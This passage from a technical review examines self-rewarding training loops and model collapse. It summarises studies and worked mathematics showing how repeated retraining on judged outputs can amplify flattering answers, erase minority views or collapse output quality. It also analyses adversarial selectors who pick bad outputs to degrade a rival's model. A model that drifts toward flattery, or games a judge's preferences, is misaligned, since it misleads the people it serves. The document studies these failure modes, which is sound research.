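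| CREAM | Same | 5 | Same | Same | Rose to 83.7%, then slipped to 82.7% |
| Ordinary, in Zhou and colleagues' experiments | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 3 | Judging examples | School mathematics | Flat: 49.4% to 49.8% |
| Meta-Rewarding | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4 | Judging examples built from OpenAssistant rankings | Agreement with human rankings | 63.2% at the start, 66.6% in round two, 63.0% at the end |
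| Ordinary, in the Temporal Self-Rewarding experiments | Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 5,000 answers from OpenAssistant and a dataset with AI feedback; 1,871 judging examples | School mathematics | Rose from 53.0% to 55.0%, mostly by round two |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding | Same | 2 | Same | Same | Rose from 53.0% to 56.3% |
| Self-Taught Evaluators | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 5 | 20,582 user requests, no preference labels | Agreement with human votes | Nearly flat: 77.8% to 78.9% |
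| Majority voting on DAPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Continuous | About 17,400 problems, without their answers | Accuracy on competition problems | Roughly doubled, then collapsed after 400 to 600 steps |

The three ordinary loops ended very differently, so collapse isn't inevitable within three to five rounds. The loop whose performance fell furthest graded answers by log(p/p₀), while the other two used a judge prompt. It also started from a model that solved 78% of the mathematics problems, so its score had further to fall. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show which of these mattered.

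### Why ranking accuracy can hide damage

A developer running such a loop might check that the model still ranks held-out preference pairs correctly. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can do very well on this kind of check even when it can no longer write coherently. After training to rank lists of four answers about driving decisions, Llama 2 7B put the best answer first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But when asked to write, it repeated the meaningless string "textt" in almost every sample.

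This happens because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between scores, which is also why absolute scores are meaningless. Suppose the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) is −1.0 for the preferred answer and −1.5 for the rejected one. If training lowers both by 30, the gap is still 0.5 and the loss doesn't change, but the model has become extremely unlikely to write either answer. The lost probability moves to other outputs, and in this run 89% of it went to "textt".

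Li and colleagues traced the fall to a shift in the model's internal state that is nearly the same for good and bad answers. In four collapsing runs, the shift lowered the scores of both good and bad answers by 15 to 65 per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, and subtracting half of its effect from the collapsed model stopped the repetition.

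They then compared 17 training runs on a general preference dataset. A separate reward model chose between each trained model's answers and those of the original base model. The better a trained model ranked unseen pairs, the less often its answers won, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The correlation was −0.79 when a second reward model judged the answers.

These runs weren't self-rewarding loops, and the outside judges were reward models, not people. The correlation also comes from comparing different training methods and settings, so it doesn't mean that better ranking always harms a model. Standard DPO, which most of the loops above use, won 66% to 68% of comparisons and didn't collapse even with three times the usual training. SimPO, a related method that drops the reference model, gives more reason for concern about long loops. Starting from a model that had already learned to follow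 instructions, it won about 63% of comparisons after the usual amount of training but 34% after three times as much, and there was no repeated string to make the problem obvious.

Looking at newly written text would have caught most of these failures. Li and colleagues also found a useful internal signal, the share of probability that remains on the base model's ten most likely tokens. It correlated with the win rate at 0.74 for one outside judge and 0.87 for the other.

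### Safety and values over the rounds

A model can keep writing fluent, well-liked answers while its values change. If it gradually stopped refusing harmful requests, or began refusing harmless ones, a benchmark of everyday questions might not detect the change. The main evaluations of the loops in the table cover helpfulness, knowledge, reasoning and judging, but don't track the trained model's refusals, moral choices or stated values across rounds. Meta-Rewarding and Temporal Self-Rewarding also reuse the original experiment's judge prompt, whose criteria don't mention harm.

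Two of the available results come close to measuring values, and both show improvement. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* reports that scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, rose from 50.5% to 51.8% over four ordinary rounds, and to 54.4% with the paper's new method. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, the judge's accuracy on safety comparisons rose from 69.2% to 85.7% after one round and to 91.5% after five.

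The safety result is surprising because the training requests were all reasoning problems. In a separate test with a single round of training, reasoning requests gave a safety score of 84.2% and coding requests 85.3%, compared with 87.0% for human-labeled comparisons about harmlessness. Llama 3 70B Instruct probably already had much of the relevant knowledge from pretraining and Meta's safety training, and practice at judging made that knowledge easier to use. The model may also have learned some of it from Mixtral, which wrote the judgments for the first round.

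This experiment trained only a judge, however, and a model that can recognize a harmful answer may still write one. To measure changes in behavior, developers would have to give the model the same harmful, harmless and disputed requests after every round and compare its answers by category. An overall average could hide a change confined to one category, like the refusals about former capitals in Yue and Vance's experiments.

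## Model collapse: training repeatedly on unselected outputs

A self-rewarding loop could deteriorate because of the grading or because of repeated training on model outputs. Research on model collapse studies loops without grading, in which each model trains on its predecessor's unselected outputs.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024, *Nature*) describes two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the rare content in the tails of the original data. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety.

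### Three sources of error

The main cause of model collapse is statistical approximation error, which comes from training on a finite sample. Druck and Smith illustrate it with a fair die that shows no 2 in ten rolls. If those rolls set the weights of a new die, the new die can never show a 2. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one face 73% of the time.

Functional expressivity error occurs when a model can't represent the data, no matter how much of it there is. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks puts many of its samples in the gap between them. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may fail to find the best version of a model that could fit the data. The next model trains on the resulting outputs and learns all these errors as if they were properties of the real data.

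### A Gaussian example

Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse. Start with a bell curve, or Gaussian, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Draw 100 samples, calculate their mean and variance, draw 100 new samples from the bell curve with those values, and repeat. If the variance is the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean divided by n, then on average

new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

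With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% in each generation. After 100 generations, it is about 37% of the original (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

Most runs lose more variance than the average indicates, because a few runs in which it happens to stay high pull the average up. The median variance falls to about 13% of its original value. Dividing by n − 1 keeps the expected variance constant, but the median still falls to about 36%. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance of a single run goes to zero with probability one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs matter more than averages, because developers of large language models can't afford to repeat the process many times.

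Suppose the numbers measure the warmth of replies to the nervous speaker, from very blunt to effusive. At first, about one reply in 22 is more than two units from the middle. By the time the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, only about one in 1,000 is that far out, assuming the mean hasn't moved. If the numbers measured political opinions instead, the tails would be minority positions, and a model could lose them and still satisfy most people who asked it a question.

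The mean does move, however, because each sample's average differs slightly from the last. After 100 generations, it is typically about 0.8 units from where it started. A run can therefore end with a narrow range of either rather blunt or rather warm replies, depending on chance.

### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The model then generated the 64 tokens following each block, producing a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation on that dataset and repeated the process. They ran each experiment five times.

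The model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. In the first condition, each generation trained for five epochs (passes through the data), and later generations saw none of the original articles. The paper reports a loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points," which presumably means a perplexity of 54 to 62. That is much worse than 34 but much better than 115, so the later models kept part of what the first had learned.

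In the second condition, each generation trained for ten epochs on data that included a random 10% of the original articles. Performance declined only slightly. This suggests that keeping a small share of the original data greatly reduces the decline, although the number of epochs also differed between conditions and could explain part of the result.

The text changed more strikingly than the averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later generations' output became more concentrated on text to which the first model assigned high probability, but it also gained a tail of errors that the first model would almost never have produced. Penalizing repeated phrases didn't help and roughly doubled perplexity.

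The outputs were partly selected, because the researchers generated text with beam search, which follows several possible continuations at once and favors the most probable. Beam search therefore overrepresented common phrasing in the synthetic data, even before any sampling or training error.

### Replacing data or adding to it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing all earlier data with each generation's synthetic output to keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, from scratch in every generation. The error on held-out text rose with each generation when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they accumulated it.

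Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers tried replacing the old data with a synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one. Performance still declined, though more slowly.

A simple case of linear regression shows why. Let c be the expected error of the first model, which learns from real data, and let n be the number of generations. Then

error when replacing data = c × n

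error when accumulating data = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

If each generation's data replaces the previous data, every generation adds the same amount, c, to the squared error. If the data accumulates instead, generation i supplies only 1/i of the total, so it adds c/i². The squared error then never exceeds cπ²/6, or about 1.64c. After ten generations, it is 10c with replacement and 1.55c with accumulation.

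The language models' original data was a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Access to a fixed outside source therefore protected the models, whether or not people had written that source. In a separate experiment with generated faces, later images still varied in major features such as gender under accumulation, but the models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. The error also rose, though far more slowly than with replacement.

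### Strong collapse and the dispute over the term

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that collapse can occur when as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic, and that mixing in real data doesn't generally prevent it.

They also studied regression, but assumed that the synthetic data follows a somewhat different rule from the real data. With a very large dataset, a simple linear model learns a weighted average of the two rules. If a share s of the data is synthetic, the extra error is approximately

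s² × (the squared difference between the two rules)

The researchers use "strong collapse" to mean that more data doesn't reduce this term. The term can still be tiny, since with 1% synthetic data it is one ten-thousandth of the extra error from using only synthetic data. With 50% it is a quarter. The finding matters most to developers who expect a larger dataset to keep improving a model. The researchers also found that the mismatch can degrade larger models more, although past a certain size the effect may reverse.

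The two results are compatible, because an error can stay below a fixed limit without ever falling to zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that much of the dispute comes from differences in how researchers define collapse. In 28 papers they found eight meanings of "model collapse", including a rapid rise in average error, any rise at all, vanishing variance, the loss of rare data and the appearance of invented data. For example, one image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The original researchers called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered it evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

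Schaeffer and colleagues find similar shifts in the work of Shumailov and colleagues. Under the Gaussian theorem, the expected distance from the original distribution also grows without limit because the mean wanders, while the shrinking variance adds only a bounded amount. Schaeffer and colleagues read the graphs in an earlier version of the paper as showing that perplexity in the language-model experiment rose at first and then settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. That would count as collapse under some definitions but not others.

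They conclude that synthetic text on the web is unlikely to make future models useless, since developers keep their real data and filter what they add. They expect models to lose rare data, but don't know how much or how fast. Two of them worked on the accumulation experiments, so they aren't independent judges of that dispute. Their forecast is about pretraining on web text, and some assumptions they call unrealistic there are normal in self-rewarding loops. These loops often discard the last round's answers, and they usually continue training the previous round's model.

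### Evidence from 2026

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 factual questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Accuracy on a separate test barely changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%. But the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how varied its word choices are, had fallen by 60% by the last set it trained on. The model also became overconfident. Accuracy on the fifth of test questions where it was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

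Sumit and colleagues point out that training on one's own outputs shouldn't cause a systematic change. If p(y) is the probability of answer y, the expected update from exact samples is proportional to

Σ p(y) × ∇log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to one, so the training updates towards different answers cancel out on average. Chance can still narrow the distribution, as in the Gaussian example, but that should take far more than five rounds.

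They traced most of the narrowing to training on each answer twice, and the rest to a common setting that excludes the least likely words during generation. When they removed both, entropy barely changed, from 0.292 in the first round to 0.296 in the last. They ran that version only once, but the result fits the theory.

In *ForTIFAI* (2025; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026), Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues propose a different remedy. During training, they ignore any token the model already gives a probability above 0.9, so that it learns mostly from less predictable text. They tested this on two models with about a billion parameters. At each of six stages, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data and the researchers added a new portion of human text.

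Their preprint's headline result is that models tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapse, measured by the number of stages before accuracy on questions about the first portion of text falls below 75%. However, the preprint's conclusion gives the figure as 1.7. The benchmark gains are smaller. On Wikipedia text, the Llama model trained this way led the ordinary one by an average of 1.9 points before any synthetic data and 1.7 points after five stages, so most of that lead has nothing to do with collapse. The exception was factual retention, where the lead grew from 0.8 points to 2.2. Sumit and colleagues tested the same remedy and found that it prevented most of the overconfidence but didn't significantly improve the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

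Very little outside data may be enough to prevent total collapse. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) describes a *Physical Review Letters* study of exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the Gaussian. A single outside data point prevents collapse in these models, even when there is vastly more synthetic data. Building a prior belief into training also prevents it.

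In the Gaussian example, adding one fresh sample from the original curve to the 100 synthetic ones in every generation keeps the expected variance from collapsing, though it levels off at only about two-thirds of its original value. The limit is almost the same with a million synthetic samples, because the fresh sample has less weight but each generation also loses proportionally less variance. ICTP, a physics institute that took part in the study, cautions that these models differ from realistic neural networks.

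### Which assumptions carry over to preference training

Preference training differs from collapse experiments mainly in that it selects between answers. In the formula from Sumit and colleagues, the updates cancel on average because every sampled answer counts equally. If a judge gives answer y a score r(y), the expected update becomes Σ p(y) × r(y) × ∇log p(y), which is usually not zero. The model then moves systematically towards answers the judge scores highly, which can be much faster than drifting by chance. Collapse experiments therefore can't predict where a self-rewarding loop will go.

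Preference training also uses rejected answers. In a collapse experiment, each generation learns to imitate the previous one's errors, but in preference training a competent judge can mark an error as the worse answer and so make it less likely. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues mention a method for image-generating models that uses synthetic data as a negative example. But training on rejected answers can also do damage that imitation can't, as when the model in Li and colleagues' driving experiment ended up repeating a meaningless string.

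Starting from pretrained weights offers some protection against collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained every model from scratch, so each model could learn only what was in its training data. Fine-tuning changes a model only partly, so the model can retain information that appears in none of its recent answers. If the variance in the Gaussian example moves only a tenth of the way to each new estimate, the expected variance after 100 generations is 90% of the original, compared with 37% when it moves all the way. The protection weakens if each round continues from the last, and OPT-125m deteriorated even though it was pretrained.

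*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model can train on synthetic data alone without collapsing if the data comes from a stable source. This applies to pipelines such as ALMoST, which took its preference pairs from fixed models. Those models can pass on their faults, but the faults don't compound over generations.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model resembles the prior belief in the exponential-family study, since both pull the model back towards something outside the latest data. How well the penalty works depends on which model it uses as the reference. In the earlier example, one round of training with β = 1 raised the warm reply's share from 20% to 40%. If the reference is always the original model and the reward stays the same, the share stays at 40% in further rounds. If developers reset the reference to the latest model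 each round, the share reaches 97% after five rounds.

Most preference loops also run for only a few rounds. In the Gaussian example with 5,000 samples, five generations reduce the expected variance by 0.1%. Schaeffer and colleagues show that, in a simple model with a fixed list of outcomes, the time to total collapse grows in proportion to the amount of data. Sampling error alone is therefore unlikely to explain the sharp declines in some self-rewarding loops. But Sumit and colleagues found substantial narrowing within five rounds from ordinary training choices, so other kinds of collapse can still occur in a few rounds.

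### Lost variety and human values

Model-collapse studies mostly measure how well a model reproduces its original data, which is different from how well it serves people. The tails of human text contain minority opinions and regional ways of speaking, but also scams and abuse, and losing any of these counts as collapse. Someone has to judge which losses matter, and the experiments described here did not include that judgment.

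They do show who is likely to be affected. Shumailov and colleagues warn that rare events are often relevant to marginalized groups, and Schaeffer and colleagues agree, though they dispute much of the wider alarm. Common stereotypes may also grow stronger. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), which trains language models repeatedly on synthetic biographies, calls this bias amplification.

Shumailov and colleagues prove a result for a fixed list of possible outcomes that may be the most informative one for disputed values. If sampling is the only source of error, a single outcome eventually remains, and each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. Suppose a model supports one side of a moral question in 70% of its answers and the other side in 30%. If each generation learns only from the previous one's answers, about 70% of runs will end with every answer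 supporting the first side, and the rest with every answer supporting the second.

That unanimity would be no evidence of which view is better, and unreliable evidence of which was originally more common. The final model couldn't recover the lost view from its own answers, so developers would need reference data to restore it and would have to decide whose answers to include.

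## Retraining on selected outputs: what the mathematics predicts

When a person or an AI judge selects a model's outputs before each retraining, the selector's preferences, rather than chance, determine which answers persist. If those preferences stay fixed and each new model reproduces its training data perfectly, a few lines of algebra are enough to predict the long-run result.

### Repeated selection as a form of RLHF

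*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) starts from image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four images for each request. The user picks one to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged images. A later model trained on JourneyDB learns from these choices, although nobody meant to label anything and the rejected images are left out.

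In their version of the process, the current model produces K candidates, a selector picks one, and the next model trains only on the picks. The selector picks candidate x₁ with probability

exp(r(x₁)) / [exp(r(x₁)) + exp(r(x₂)) + … + exp(r(x_K))]

With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. If retraining reproduces the picks exactly, an answer's new probability is its old one multiplied by a factor for how often it wins:

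pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × average of { K × exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + sum of exp(r) over K − 1 rivals] }

When K is large, the sum in the denominator, divided by K, settles at Zₜ, the average of exp(r) over all the model's answers. The formula then becomes

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × exp(r(x)) / Zₜ

Mathematicians call this exponential tilting. After t rounds the factors have multiplied, so that

pₜ(x) is proportional to p₀(x) × exp(t × r(x))

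The exact solution for RLHF is p₀ × exp(r/β) / Z, so t rounds of selection give the same result as RLHF with β = 1/t. Ten rounds are equivalent to a penalty of β = 0.1, and each further round weakens the penalty. The same arithmetic explains why the warm reply's share reached 97% in the earlier example, where developers reset the reference model each round.

In an illustrative example, a model gives plain answers 60% of the time, long ones 30% and flattering ones 10%, and the selector's rewards for them are 0, 0.2 and 0.5. These preferences are mild, since the selector would pick a flattering answer over a plain one 62% of the time.

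| Round | Plain | Long | Flattering | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 53% | 32% | 15% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 23% | 31% | 46% | 0.29 |
| 10 | 3% | 13% | 84% | 0.45 |

After five rounds, the three kinds of answer are more evenly mixed than at the start, so a developer who monitored only variety would see an improvement. After ten rounds, most of the variety is gone.

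Offering fewer candidates per choice slows the process. With two, the first round raises the share of flattering answers to 12% instead of 15%. With K candidates, no answer can become more than K times as common in a single round.

### Why the reward peaks and the variety goes

With many candidates, the average of exp(r) changes in each round by an exact amount:

new average = old average + variance of exp(r) / old average

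The reward therefore rises as long as the answers differ in reward, and stops rising when they all score the same. For any K of at least two, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the gain is at least

(K − 1)/K × variance of exp(r) / exp(r*)

where r* is the highest reward within the starting model's reach. It follows that the average reward approaches its maximum and its variance goes to zero.

The proof assumes that the reward has an upper limit and that the starting model gives some probability to answers at or near it. The whole distribution converges only if some of the starting model's answers have exactly the top reward. The loop then keeps only those answers, in their original proportions. If four-fifths of the flattering answers were in English and one-fifth in French, and the selector scored both alike, the split between languages would never change.

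The title's claim about human preferences depends on whose preferences r represents, since the mathematics is the same for the public, a few enthusiastic users or an AI judge that overrates flattery. Ferbach and colleagues note that the people who selected images for one public dataset were mostly from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and they suspect a similar bias in JourneyDB.

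Another experiment tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each round, an image generator produced 50,000 images and comparisons narrowed them down to 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator ended up producing almost only airplanes.

In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This favors clear images, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. The class proportions grew more unequal from round to round, with similar results in three separate runs. Precision, which measures how realistic individual images are, went up, so a person inspecting the images one at a time would probably have approved of them. The reward named no class to favor, just as Yue and Vance's judges had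 no instruction to reject answers about former capitals.

### A selector that is only partly right

A biased selector can still help for a while. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a verifier with somewhat biased beliefs that accepts or rejects each output. In linear regression, filtering improves the model at first because it removes noise. In the long run, the model's estimate converges to the center of the verifier's beliefs. If those beliefs are biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the final estimate.

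The early gains can be large. In one experiment, a model that generates handwritten digits started from 500 real images. After 40 rounds of filtered retraining, its digits looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 images. The same model deteriorated badly when it was retrained without filtering.

### What reference data changes

Suppose each round's training data is a mixture, with a share s of selected outputs and the rest reference data:

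pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − s) × p_ref(x) + s × pₜ(x) × exp(r(x)) / Zₜ

The first term sets a floor. Whatever the selector does, no answer can fall below 1 − s times its share of the reference data. With many candidates, the loop settles at a point for which Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, give a formula:

p(x) = (1 − s) × p_ref(x) × Z / (Z − s × exp(r(x)))

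Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If half of each round's data in the illustrative example is reference data with the original 60/30/10 split, Z is about 1.18, and the shares settle near 52% plain, 31% long and 17% flattering. The flattering share is still well above its original 10%, so reference data reduces the selector's influence but doesn't remove it.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) stays above its value in the reference data, so some benefit of selection remains. They also bound how far the model can move if the reference share exceeds 1 − 1/K for K candidates, which is half with two candidates and three-quarters with four. For example, with two candidates and two-thirds reference data, no answer can become more than twice as common as it is in the reference data. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the earlier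 example settles without meeting them.

When the confidence experiment was repeated on CIFAR-10 with two-thirds real images in each round, the classes stayed roughly equal in size, and the average reward still rose before leveling off.

Real raters disagree with one another and with themselves. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) add this noise to the model. They find that a loop without reference data still converges, but a small change in the rewards can completely change the outcome. If the selector in the example gave long and flattering answers the same top reward, they would end at 75% and 25%, in proportion to their original shares. If flattering answers scored just 0.01 more, they would eventually take over entirely, but they would need about 400 rounds to reach 95%, so this instability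 matters little in loops of a few rounds. Zhao and colleagues also prove that a reference share above 1 − 1/K gives a single end point, which shifts only slightly when the rewards change slightly.

None of these theorems requires the reference data to come from people. Samples saved from the starting model work too, and they preserve whatever mixture of human and synthetic influences that model had.

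### When the model supplies the reward

In a self-rewarding loop, the reward changes whenever the model does. The simplest case uses the model's own log-probability as the reward, r(x) = log pₜ(x). Since exp(log p) is just p, the formula for one round becomes

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x)² / Zₜ

Every round squares the probabilities and rescales them. The same starting model, with 60% plain, 30% long and 10% flattering answers, goes to 78%, 20% and 2% after one round, and to 94%, 6% and 0.1% after two. The odds of a plain answer over a long one rise from 2:1 to 4:1, then to 16:1. The loop amplifies whichever answers were most common in the starting model, whereas the outside selector made flattering answers dominate even though they were rare. A stronger penalty for moving away from the current model only slows the amplification.

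Squaring the answer probabilities can help when the model's likeliest answer to a mathematics problem is correct, turning a 60% success rate into 94% in two rounds. If the likeliest answer is wrong, the model becomes just as certain of it, as with majority voting. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this process sharpening and reports that favoring answers with a high overall probability improved results on a range of reasoning tasks, compared with always choosing the likeliest next word. It also proves that the method's limits depend on how much probability the base model gives to good answers.

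For open-ended requests, a log-probability reward can favor a rare kind of answer that the model always words the same way over a common kind that it words in many ways. The example treats each kind of answer as a single item, but log-probability is computed for exact wordings. Suppose the plain and long answers are each spread evenly over 100 wordings, while every flattering answer is the same stock sentence. Each plain wording then has a probability of 0.6%, and the stock sentence has 10%. Squaring these probabilities raises the flattering share from 10% to 69% in one round.

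### The guarantee in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyzes this log-probability loop when each round has only n training examples. It describes the initial model by a "condition number", the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. A model that gives its most likely answer a 60% probability on every prompt has a condition number of about 1.7, while one that spreads its probability almost evenly over 1,000 answers has one of about 1,000.

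The paper proves that a single round can fail when this number is comparable to n. Failure means that the new model gives its top answer a probability of one-half or less. More rounds help, because the effect of low initial confidence shrinks exponentially. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

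1/(γ × δ × √n) × (1/√c + a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds)

Here c is the lowest probability the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between its top answer and the runner-up. The theorem assumes that both stay above zero, that the model can represent the ideal result of training, and that the penalty for changing the model is weak.

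The assumption about c is hard to meet for long answers. If a model predicts each of 100 tokens with 90% probability, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.003%. The bound is then informative only with roughly tens of thousands of examples per round, and for an answer of 500 tokens no realistic number would be enough. The theorem fits short answers much better than the conversational ones in most self-rewarding experiments.

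Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee is about the model's confidence, not the quality of its responses. The theorem defines the "optimal" response as the one to which the final model assigns the highest probability. In the squaring example, reaching 94% plain answers counts as success whether or not people prefer plain answers. The paper states that early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference."

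The paper also describes the result, less carefully, as a safeguard against a flawed starting model amplifying its own biases. The effect of the starting model's low confidence fades, but the effect of which answer it considers likeliest persists, and in the exact version of the loop that answer determines everything that follows. The theorem can therefore explain why a self-rewarding loop becomes consistent, but not why it should become better by human standards. That would require a separate reason to think the model's likeliest answers are the ones people want.

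### Hostile selectors

Some selectors may want the model to get worse. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. Let φ be the share of hostile selectors, r the genuine users' reward and r′ the hostile one. With many candidates, the genuine users' average of exp(r) changes in each round by

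(1 − φ) × variance of exp(r) / average of exp(r) + φ × covariance of exp(r) and exp(r′) / average of exp(r′)

The first part is never negative. The second is positive if the hostile selectors tend to like the same answers as everyone else, and the loop then still improves. If they tend to like the answers others dislike, the reward can fall or oscillate. In the illustrative example, hostile selectors with exactly opposite preferences need to make up about 56% of all selectors to lower the genuine reward in the first round.

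The formula doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so an AI judge that supplies some of the labels and prefers what people dislike has the same effect.

Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defense when the covariance is negative. Their proof gives only a lower limit on the reward, so the reward could fall below its level in the real data but will not necessarily do so. The floor described earlier still applies, so with half reference data, every kind of answer keeps at least half the share it has in the reference data, but the hostile selectors can still influence the rest.

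### Models that train on each other's outputs

Models increasingly train on text and images from other models. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, prove that two such models converge to a single stable point if both train on a large enough share of real data. The result at that point differs from what real data alone would give by an amount at most proportional to the share of synthetic data.

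Convergence doesn't guarantee that more human selection helps. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with two image generators, one generator's users preferred warm colors and the other's preferred cool ones. Both generators trained on half real and half selected images. The researchers then gave the warm generator 2,000 more selected images per round, which raised its selected share to 60%. This increased its users' reward when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool generator, but reduced it when that share was larger, because many of the additional images reflected the other users' taste.

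Zhang and colleagues also construct an example in which the selected data favors the right direction but feedback between a text model and an image model reverses the effect. That example is less convincing than the experiment because, with the numbers they chose, repeated updates would move the two models away from the stable point instead of towards it.

### Selectors who disagree

So far, a loop without reference data has always lost its variety in the end. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, show that this isn't inevitable when selectors want different things. In each choice, one reward applies with probability q and another with probability 1 − q:

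pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × [q × exp(r₁(x)) / Z₁ + (1 − q) × exp(r₂(x)) / Z₂]

As one group's favorite answers become rare, the few that remain gain more from each of that group's choices. Both groups' favorites survive, and their shares approach q and 1 − q, provided that the two sets of favorites do not overlap, each set has some probability at the start, all other answers lose share in every round, and each group scores the other's favorites much lower than its own.

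A case with just two answers shows how much the last condition matters. Let each group score its favorite g points above the other answer. Solving the equation for a stable mixture shows that the minority's answer survives only if

q < exp(g) / (1 + exp(g))

where q is the majority's share of the choices. The right-hand side is the probability that a member of the majority would pick their own favorite in a straight choice. With g = 3 it is 95%, and a 70% majority ends up with 72% of the answers. With g = 0.5 it is 62%, so the same majority takes everything. Minority views with mild support on both sides are therefore the ones most at risk.

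The CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern. Falahati and colleagues report the entropy of the class proportions, which converts into an equivalent number of equally common classes. Two equally frequent preferences left the equivalent of 3.0 classes, and a 60/40 split left 2.2. A 70/30 split left 1.04, nearly total collapse. Five equal preferences left 5.4 of the original ten. Variety can survive without reference data, but only among outputs that somebody selects often enough.

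When the groups' favorites are far apart, the final mixture is provably a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of a fair compromise. The weights, q and 1 − q, are how often each group gets to choose, so the compromise is fair only to the extent that those frequencies are.

The order of selection matters too. If every answer has to pass both selectors in turn, their rewards add up, and the loop favors the answer with the highest total. *The Alignment Game* (2025) studies a related process in which a model's owner selects first and the public second. Depending on how much their preferences overlap, the model collapses onto what both like, converges on a lowest common denominator, or follows the owner's preferences with some refinement by the public.

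### Users whose tastes change with the outputs

People may come to like what they see often. Wei and colleagues represent this by shifting users' preferences slightly in each round towards the average features of the model's latest outputs. Without reference data, any item can become a stable end point, where it is all the model produces and all users want. An item reaches this point if its initial advantage is large enough.

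In a simulation on CIFAR-10, users initially preferred airplanes, and airplanes grew from about 10% of the images to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the simulated users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. If surveyed at the end of either run, the users would report being satisfied, but the loop would have produced part of that satisfaction.

With 90% reference data in each round, both runs stayed close to equal proportions. The theory also guarantees a single end point, wherever the model and users start, if the share of selected outputs is small enough. But this guarantee is extremely conservative. At the experiment's preference strength, it covers only selected shares below about one in ten billion, while the experiment was stable at one in ten. Even for users with almost no preferences, it requires the selected share to be below one-sixth.

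The content of the reference data can matter more than its quantity. Another experiment aimed to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each above 8% of the images, although users initially preferred airplanes. When half of each round's data was reference data split equally among all ten classes, all four ended below 8%. When the reference mixture was chosen to protect them, all four stayed above 8%, even though reference data made up only a third of the total. The method computes the optimal mixture automatically, but only after someone has decided which classes to protect and how common they should be.
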